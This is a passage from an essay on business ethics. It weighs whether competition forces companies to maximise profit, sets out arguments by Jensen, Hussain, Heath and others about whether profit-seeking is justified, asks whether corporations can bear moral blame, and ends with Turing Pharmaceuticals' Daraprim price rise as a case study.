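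A small seller may have maximised its overall profit even though it bid badly, because a skilled trading desk might have cost more than it added in auction earnings. But a later study by Hortaçsu, Puller and others found that managers' education, as well as company size, affected how sophisticated the bidding was. This suggests that some of the lost profit came from a lack of skill.

The best evidence of error comes from an experiment. In *Does Management Matter?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave 17 large textile companies near Mumbai free advice from a consulting firm. Some of the companies, chosen at random, got months of help with basics such as recording faults, maintaining machines and tracking stock. The others got only a short diagnosis. In the first year, productivity in the plants that got the full help rose by 17 per cent relative to the others. The researchers estimated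 that each of these plants gained about $300,000 a year.

Many owners had not heard of the practices or had doubted that they would raise profits. They adopted the practices once they learned more, so they probably had not been giving up profit for some other purpose. They may have delayed partly because good advice is expensive and its quality is hard to judge in advance.

The study also suggests why competition had not solved the problem. Owners hesitated to trust managers from outside the family, so a well-run company often stopped growing when it ran out of male relatives to put in charge. High tariffs also kept out foreign cloth. When researchers returned about nine years after the experiment began, the plants had dropped around half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still better managed than the others. Few practices had spread from one company to another, contrary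 to Alchian's expectation that companies would copy success.

Companies can also fail to maximise profit because of how they divide up decisions. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024), Hortaçsu and another group of colleagues used internal data from a large American airline, where one department chose the possible fares and another decided how many seats to offer at each. The resulting prices differed from what a single profit-maximiser would have charged, but they made sense as the result of separate departments' decisions. Some of the difference may come from simplifying a very complicated problem to make it manageable.

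Together, these studies are evidence against the belief that competition quickly removes any company that falls short of maximum profit. They are much weaker evidence that companies pursue other aims, because most of the shortfalls came from habit or ignorance and benefited nobody in particular.

### How much room competition leaves

Julie Nelson thinks people believe companies must strive for every last dollar partly because they confuse two meanings of competition. Newspapers use the word for large companies fighting over market share. Economists who say that competition enforces efficiency mean competition among the many small, powerless sellers of the perfect-competition model. Nelson describes companies with a large market share, a patent or a famous brand as "more creators of markets than slaves to them", since they have escaped some of the pressure those small sellers face.

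They therefore have what she calls slack, revenue beyond what they need to cover their costs. Many spend it on corporate jets, lobbyists and unwise acquisitions, and remain in business. She also cites Bloom and John Van Reenen's finding that the quality of management varies widely between companies. She suggests that if a company can survive while wasting money, it could also survive while spending the same money on its workers or on cutting pollution.

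As Nelson acknowledges, economists associated with the University of Chicago reply that a dominant company may be so afraid of new competitors that it behaves as efficiently as a small one. That could be true in a particular case, but someone who assumes that every surviving company is efficient, and then explains away each apparent exception, has learned nothing from the companies' survival. Nelson calls this reasoning a tautology in her 2010 working paper.

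Nelson accepts that companies generally have to consider what their competitors do, and that some industries, such as contract clothing assembly, are very competitive worldwide. She does not claim that all companies have slack. The better reply to her is that even a company with slack has only a limited amount.

Suppose three companies each sell 10 million units a year at $10 each. Their costs per unit, including an ordinary return to investors, are $8, $9.90 and $10. The first can spend up to $20 million a year on higher wages or cleaner production without falling below that return. The second can spend $1 million, and the third can spend nothing unless it gets something back, such as more loyal workers. Competition might therefore be a fair excuse for maximising profit at the third company, but a poor one at the first.

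Investors limit the first company less than people often suppose. The legal scholar Kent Greenfield, whom Nelson quotes, argues that when managers put other groups ahead of shareholders, the share price falls and such companies are "squeezed out of the market". But a lower share price does not raise production costs. It matters if the company needs to sell new shares, pays its staff in shares, or the lower price attracts a takeover bid. A company that funds its investments from earnings and has a secure controlling owner can ignore a low share price for years.

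Pressure from rivals builds up more slowly and is harder to avoid. If the first company spends its whole $20 million on wages, it has $20 million less for new plant. A rival that also has costs of $8 but reinvests its surplus can expand and push the price down. At a price of $9, the first company has only $10 million a year to spend, and at $8.50 it has $5 million. How long this takes depends on how readily other companies can copy the first company's methods and grow. The mills near Mumbai had done little copying and had grown little.

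## What follows for praising or blaming companies?

If a company would fail unless it maximised profit, its managers have some excuse for doing so. But an excuse is weaker than a justification, and instrumental rationality provides neither. A burglar who wears gloves has chosen an effective means to his end, but that doesn't make the burglary any better. Anyone who moves from "rational for the company" to "justified" also has to argue that the end is worth the harm to other people, as Michael Jensen tried to do.

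### Jensen's case for maximising value

In 1976 Jensen and Meckling had thought it misleading to ask what a company's objective should be. In a 2001 article, "Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function", Jensen answered the question. He argued that managers should maximise the total market value of all the financial claims on the company, debt as well as shares. Part of his case concerns what a company needs in order to act sensibly:

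1. A company acts rationally only if its managers can tell better plans from worse ones.
2. Managers who have to maximise several things at once cannot do this when the things conflict.
3. A company therefore needs a single objective.

The rest concerns why the objective should be market value. Hussain (2012), in *Corporations, Profit Maximization and the Personal Sphere*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

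1. A company takes goods and labour out of the economy and puts products back.
2. The price of the products reflects what they are worth to buyers, and the cost of the inputs reflects what those were worth elsewhere.
3. So profit measures how much the company adds to social welfare, provided that everything has a price and there are no monopolies or externalities.
4. So social welfare is greatest when every company maximises its total value.
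5. Companies ought to do whatever makes social welfare greatest.

Welfare here means the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. *Business ethics and moral theory*, an essay on utilitarian approaches to business, gives the example of a company with $1 million to invest. If buyers would pay $1.5 million for one product and $1.3 million for another, the company does more for welfare by making the first.

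Friedman thought managers should seek profit because shareholders employ them. Jensen's argument does not give shareholders this special place, and the two views can conflict. When a company owes more than it is worth, its shareholders may favour a gamble that lowers its total value, but under Jensen's rule the managers should refuse it.

The argument that a company needs a single objective does not show that the objective must be profit alone. A board could maximise profit minus 50 cents for each dollar of damage to outsiders, and this single objective would rank plans as definitely as profit does. An agent probably does not need a formula at all, since people care about both a career and a family without one.

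A more serious worry, raised by Jensen and shared by Friedman, is that managers with several aims are hard to hold to account. Hussain accepts that several aims may have drawbacks like this, but he thinks they have to be weighed against the benefits. If GlaxoSmithKline were the only company able to supply cheap AIDS drugs in Africa, some loss of managerial focus could hardly matter more than thousands of lives.

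### Whether profit leads to welfare

Jones and Felps (2013), in *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare*, break the argument that pursuing profit improves welfare into four steps and find all of them weak. The steps are that markets are competitive, that pursuing shareholders' wealth makes companies efficient, that efficient companies make society richer, and that greater wealth makes people better off.

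Jensen makes exceptions to his rule for monopolies and externalities. Jones and Felps argue that we can't assume the rule is roughly right even where markets are roughly competitive. They rely on a theorem, published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, that if one of the conditions for the best outcome fails, meeting more of the others can make matters worse.

Suppose the monopoly that sells 40 units at $60 each also causes $50 of damage to outsiders with every unit it sells. Its customers gain $800, it earns $1,600 and outsiders lose $2,000, for a net benefit of $400. If competitors then force the price down to the unit cost of $20, sales double. Customers gain $3,200, nobody makes a profit and outsiders lose $4,000, so competition has turned the net benefit into a net loss of $800.

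The theorem doesn't support giving up profit in general, either. A well-meaning company still needs to know which way to depart from maximum profit. If the same monopoly cut its price to $50 out of kindness to its customers, it would sell ten more units and reduce the net benefit to $250.

Jones and Felps argue that a company known to care only for its shareholders will struggle to gain trust. They cite a study by Jeffrey Dyer and Wujin Chu, in which dealing with the least trusted customer cost a car-parts supplier about five times as much as dealing with the most trusted one. Jensen could accept this. He recommended "enlightened value maximization", in which managers treat employees and suppliers well because it is profitable, and may avoid telling them that value is the sole purpose. But suppliers who suspect that a company will be fair only while fairness is profitable have reason to cooperate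 less fully.

Jones and Felps's evidence on wealth and happiness is dated. They report that among countries with incomes above $10,000 a head, income explained only 1.6 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that happiness kept rising with income for most of the Americans they studied, well past the level at which it had levelled off in earlier research. So greater wealth probably makes most people somewhat happier.

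Who gets the wealth matters a great deal, however. *Business ethics and moral theory* gives the example of a cook who can spend $100 on 25 good, cheap meals that poor people will buy for $5 each, or on one luxurious meal that a rich person will buy for $150. The luxurious meal brings twice the profit, $50 instead of $25, but it would be odd to think it does more good. The rich person offers more because he has more money. Animals have no money, so their suffering affects profit only when someone will pay to prevent it.

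Even with these objections, profit-maximisation still has to be compared with the alternative. Jones and Felps want managers to aim directly at the well-being of the people a company affects, but they left the full defence of that goal to a later article. Managers would have to estimate that well-being, and they might do so badly or in their own favour.

Defenders of profit-seeking can also admit that it does harm in particular cases and still recommend it as a general policy. *Business ethics and moral theory* distinguishes two ways to do this. On the first, managers should follow the rule that would be best if every company followed it, whatever other companies are doing. On the second, each manager should aim at whatever will lead her to do the most good, which will usually be profit. The two views differ when a tannery manager knows that dumping waste in a pit will poison people's water.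 If she was aiming at profit only because that usually does good, she has no reason to pursue it here. She has a slightly better defence if she was following the best general rule, but a rule with an exception for known poisonings would surely do better than one without.

Robson (2018), in *To Profit Maximize, or Not to Profit Maximize*, also argues that even if companies have to contribute as much as they can to social welfare, it does not follow that they have to maximise their profits. He thinks this refutes every view on which they do.

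### Whether companies owe society the most they can give

Hussain objects to the premise that companies ought to do whatever maximises social welfare. He imagines Beta Lending, a small bank with historic ties to the black community in West Philadelphia. Its chief executive proposes that it seek a reasonable profit while helping minorities buy homes. The board, shareholders and employees all agree, and the bank earns somewhat less than it could. If Jensen's argument is sound, the bank is doing wrong.

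The argument applies just as well to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, which in Hussain's example admits visitors free. It too is a corporation that uses electricity and labour to produce something people would pay for. It could charge visitors, and could even sell shares, but few people think it has a duty to do either.

Hussain explains these reactions by what he calls the personal sphere, the part of life in which people may pursue their own projects even when they could do more good in some other way. A person may learn the piano while others are starving. She may also open a restaurant or run a museum with friends, and on Hussain's view a company is the same kind of joint project, made from time and money that its members were free to use as they liked. If the efficiency argument gave companies a duty to maximise profit, it would seem to give individuals a duty to maximise their own bank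 balances too.

A defender of Jensen could answer that society gains so much from profit-maximising companies that the loss of freedom is worth it. Hussain admits that this might be true, but he knows of no systematic attempt to weigh the gains against the loss. Robson, who replies to Hussain's critique in the same article, has his own challenge. It does not depend on a personal sphere, since it would hold even if companies owed society everything they could contribute.

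Hussain's examples are convincing partly because everyone in them agrees. ExxonMobil is harder to see as a shared personal project, because many of its owners hold shares through funds without choosing the individual companies, and many of its workers came for the wage. The personal sphere also permits both profit-seeking and restraint. It removes the supposed duty to maximise profit, so Beta Lending deserves no blame and perhaps some praise, but it doesn't require the owners of a tobacco company to do anything other than maximise profit. The sphere's limits still constrain them. On the strongest version Hussain describes, drawn from Kant, people may choose their own ends only while they respect others' rights and give help that requires little sacrifice.

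### Competing without exploiting market failures

In *Ethics for Capitalists*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2023) accepts profit-seeking as long as it is consistent with the purpose of markets, which he takes to be efficiency. An outcome is efficient in this sense (Pareto-efficient) if making anyone better off would make someone else worse off. Under perfect competition, buyers and sellers reach such an outcome by each pursuing their own advantage. Heath therefore thinks companies may treat each other as opponents in a game and ignore some duties that would bind them elsewhere.

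But good players do not exploit every gap in a game's rules. Heath's main rule, according to Rauterberg's *The Corporation's Place in Society* (2016), is that managers may not pursue shareholders' interests by exploiting a market failure, where the market allocates goods inefficiently. A review of Heath's 2014 book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, adds that companies should not lobby against regulations designed to correct such failures.

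Some of the earlier cases are easy to classify under Heath's rule. An airline that takes passengers from a rival by cutting fares is competing fairly, because the rival loses through a change in prices that benefits passengers. A paper mill that saves money by releasing waste into other people's water is exploiting an externality, which would be wrong under the rule even where it is legal.

Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that Heath permits too much even in a perfect market. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, and Bob, who grows a new blue variety. Fashion changes, the price of red apples collapses and Ann starves. The allocation is efficient before and after the change, and nobody has exploited a market failure. Heath answers that the overall benefits of competition outweigh such harms, and that the state can redistribute wealth.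 But redistribution makes somebody worse off, and Heath had recommended markets largely because everybody could gain from them.

Another problem is that real markets often fail. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, doubts that rules derived from perfect competition apply to them at all. Endörfer and Larue argue that Heath faces a dilemma: limiting managers to the bargains that a perfect market would have produced requires knowledge that nobody has, but allowing any bargain that benefits both sides sets the standard far too low.

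A related complaint is about fairness. Heath leaves equality mostly to the welfare state, but actual welfare states leave a good deal of injustice in place, and *Justice Failure* (2018) argues that managers should also avoid profiting from this injustice. Mejia and Mass note that Heath's theory once covered professional managers and now covers everyone who does business. Pouryousefi (2023), reviewing *Ethics for Capitalists*, objects that Heath often writes of what "we accept" about markets without showing that people accept it.

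The dilemma is mainly a problem for the strict version of Heath's rule. The mill's manager does not need a complete model of the economy to know that her waste harms her neighbours. Endörfer and Larue suggest she could follow a rule of making mutually beneficial bargains, not discriminating against people, and not exploiting a market failure when she can foresee significant harm from it.

### Can the company itself be to blame?

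Peter French thought that a company could itself be held responsible for harm it does for profit, because its decision structure gives it intentions of its own. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* replies that intentions are not enough. A chess computer can be said to intend a move, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into blossoming as though it were spring, but nobody blames the computer or the tree. The article argues that building moral rules into a company's procedures would not make it a moral agent, any more than programming them into a robot would make the robot one.

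In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Philip Pettit requires more than intention. He thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice where something of value is at stake, can understand and judge the options, and can control what it does based on that judgment. The apple tree meets none of these conditions. A board can meet all of them, since it can ask whether a product will kill people, record its answer and withdraw the product. It can also ask whether its own rules are good enough, which a robot that only follows rules cannot do. A critic will say that the directors are doing all the judging, which brings back the question of whether a group's judgments are really its own.

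Pettit also has a practical reason for blaming companies, which he illustrates with the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Each person involved had a partial excuse, so if only individuals can be responsible, nobody can be blamed for much of what went wrong. In 1990 a manslaughter prosecution of the ferry's operator collapsed because under English law a company was guilty only if a senior individual was personally guilty. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that requirement. A British jury may now convict a company if somebody died because of a gross breach of its duty of care, and the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of that breach.

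Punishing a company is still awkward. The philosopher John Danley complained in 1980 that it cannot be "kicked, whipped, imprisoned, or hanged by the neck until dead". In *Granite Construction Co. v. Superior Court*, a 1983 California case, the judge held that a company could be prosecuted for manslaughter but acknowledged that a fine was the only available penalty. Danley pointed out that a fine falls on shareholders with little control over the company, on customers through higher prices, or on workers who lose their jobs.

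This is a good reason to choose penalties carefully. Shareholders who received the savings from leaving a machine unguarded have a weak claim to keep them, though some may have bought their shares after the accident. A British court can also order a convicted company to correct the fault and publicise its conviction, which puts pressure on the people who run it. If the company is the culprit, reform means changing its procedures and aims, because new managers may do the same thing if these stay the same. The company's guilt does not cancel an employee's own, and her duty is then to raise the fault and stop supporting a procedure she knows is dangerous.

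### The people who act and the rules that reward them

Manuel Velasquez thinks only a company's members can be guilty of what the company does. In "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983), he argues that an agent is responsible for an act only if it formed the intention to do it and carried out the act with its own body. A company has no body except those of its members, who are agents in their own right. In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), David Rönnegard argues that companies also lack the autonomy that moral agency requires.

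One might object that a man who hires a killer is guilty although he never touches the victim. Velasquez can reply that the man did the hiring himself, and that in a company, too, there is always a person who signed, ordered or kept quiet. His view suits cases in which somebody knew what was happening. It also guards against a real abuse, in which executives agree to a fine that other people will pay and keep their jobs and bonuses.

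On this view, courts should punish individuals according to what they knew and could have prevented, and reform should make it clear who answers for each decision. Investigators would have to look beyond the person who carried out the act, since the experiments on delegation found that people who hand over a nasty choice escape much of the punishment for it. An employee cannot excuse herself by saying that the company did it. If her manager asks her to forge a safety certificate, she should refuse, though a clerk with a family to support deserves more sympathy than a director who could afford to resign. The view's weakness shows in the case of the *Herald*, where small faults added up to a disaster far out of proportion to any one of them.

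*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* favours putting more effort into changing the law than into moral criticism of companies. American governments once granted corporate charters for public purposes and revoked them when companies betrayed those purposes. As that practice died out, the article suggests, people turned to business ethics as a substitute. On this approach, a fine is meant to change behaviour and need not express blame. Suppose a company can save $3 million by dumping waste and has a one in four chance of being caught. A fine of more than $12 million would make dumping lose money on average, so even a company that cares only about profit would have reason not to do it.

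An employee's main duties would then be to obey the law and, as a citizen, to support better laws. These duties are too limited when the law is slow to change. This view also leaves out the part companies play in making the rules. Jones and Felps ask why a company that pursues only its own interest in the market would serve the public interest in politics. A company that lobbies for a loophole has little reason to blame the legislature for it.

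Still, some corporate conduct is a matter for the legislature first. Economists say a company is rent-seeking when it tries to gain from privileges, such as a licence that keeps out competitors, rather than from making something people want. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that when rent-seeking harms society, the government has failed, not the market. Removing the privilege may then do more good than appealing to managers' consciences.

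These answers can all be true at once. For example, if two people steal a piano together, each is fully to blame, and the building's owner may also need a better lock.

### The company as a psychopath

The legal scholar Joel Bakan argued in his book *The Corporation* (2004), and in the documentary made with it, that the law requires a company to pursue its own interest relentlessly, whatever harm this does to others. With the help of Robert Hare, a psychologist who had developed a standard test for psychopathy, he compared companies' conduct with the traits of a psychopath, such as manipulativeness, lack of empathy and inability to feel remorse. He did not think the people in companies were psychopaths, and he believed that many of them were decent at home but set their decency aside at work.

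Comparing a company to a psychopath assumes that the company is a single agent with aims and something like a character. This assumes more than Jensen and Meckling would allow, and in one respect more than Pettit does, because a company can have goals without having an interest of its own to be selfish about. If group agents feel nothing, a company lacks remorse as a thermostat does, whereas a psychopath lacks a feeling that other humans have. Any empathy in a company has to come from its members, and it affects what the company does if the procedures let them act on it.

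Bakan's account of the law is too strong as well. Courts seldom stop directors from giving up profit, and many companies have owners who want other things. Hare later objected to the film's treatment of his work, saying that most companies would not meet the criteria.

The diagnosis could also weaken the case for condemning companies. Some philosophers think that real psychopaths are less blameworthy than other people because they cannot grasp moral reasons. If companies were like that, it would make sense to restrain them but little sense to be indignant with them. Bakan mainly concludes that governments should regulate companies more firmly, which does not depend on whether a company has a personality.

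### The price of Daraprim

In August 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals paid $55 million for the American rights to Daraprim, a drug more than sixty years old. It treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems, including those with AIDS. Turing raised the price from $13.50 a tablet to $750. The drug had no patent protection, but nobody else sold a version of it in the United States. That December Turing's chief executive, Martin Shkreli, said he should have raised the price further because "my investors expect me to maximize profits."

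The price rise looked like an effective way to make a profit. Turing raised the price from $13.50 to $750 a tablet, so revenue would rise even if it lost 98 per cent of its sales. Patients with a dangerous infection could not easily do without the drug, and insurers or hospitals often paid for it. Shkreli predicted in an email that the drug would bring in $375 million a year, nearly all of it profit, for three years or more. He did not account for the public outcry, congressional investigation and years of litigation that followed. A court later put the excess profit at $64.6 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Instrumental rationality depends on what a person could reasonably expect at the time, so the plan may have been rational in this sense, though a careful planner would have allowed for some of the trouble. If it was, that shows only that Turing was good at pursuing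 its own aims.

A company that wants as much money as possible and sets its prices accordingly is coherent. Shkreli defended his prices by appealing to the rules of capitalism, while his company, Turing, used contracts to keep makers of generic copies from obtaining samples of the drug and its active ingredient. That defence was inconsistent with the company's conduct, because someone who relies on competition to justify high prices should not prevent it. But Turing could have dropped the defence and kept the policy, and it would then have been coherent and just as harsh to patients.

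The end is much harder to justify. Jensen's argument does not apply, because he excludes monopolies. The tablets were not scarce, so the higher price was not needed to direct them to the people who wanted them most, which is part of economists' defence of charging what buyers will bear. The increase mainly moved $736.50 a tablet from patients, insurers and hospitals to Turing, and if any patients went without treatment because of it, that loss benefited no one. Turing's contracts also made it harder for high profits to serve a purpose by attracting competitors. Under Heath's rule, Turing was exploiting a market failure.

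Shkreli also said that the money would pay for research into better treatments. That might justify charging more than $13.50, but only by enough to fund worthwhile research. He also had no duty to shareholders to take all the profit available. Even in Delaware, the business judgment rule would have protected a board that chose a moderate price to preserve the company's reputation.

Whether the price rise served Turing's members depends on which members and when. Investors who had backed Shkreli in the hope of large returns may have wanted it, at least until the lawsuits. It was worse for any investor who would have given up some of her return to keep the drug affordable, and Shkreli ignored such investors when he spoke about what his investors expected. The employees had jobs for a few years before the company went bankrupt. The patients would have had the same complaint even if every member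 had grown rich and been happy with the result.

The authorities eventually acted against Turing and Shkreli for blocking competitors, not for charging $750 for the tablet, which was legal. In 2021 the company, by then renamed Vyera, and its parent agreed to pay up to $40 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission and several states. In 2022 Judge Denise Cote found that Shkreli had illegally delayed competition, ordered him to give up the $64.6 million and banned him from the pharmaceutical industry for life. Congress had already passed a law in 2019 that lets makers of generic drugs sue for the samples they need.
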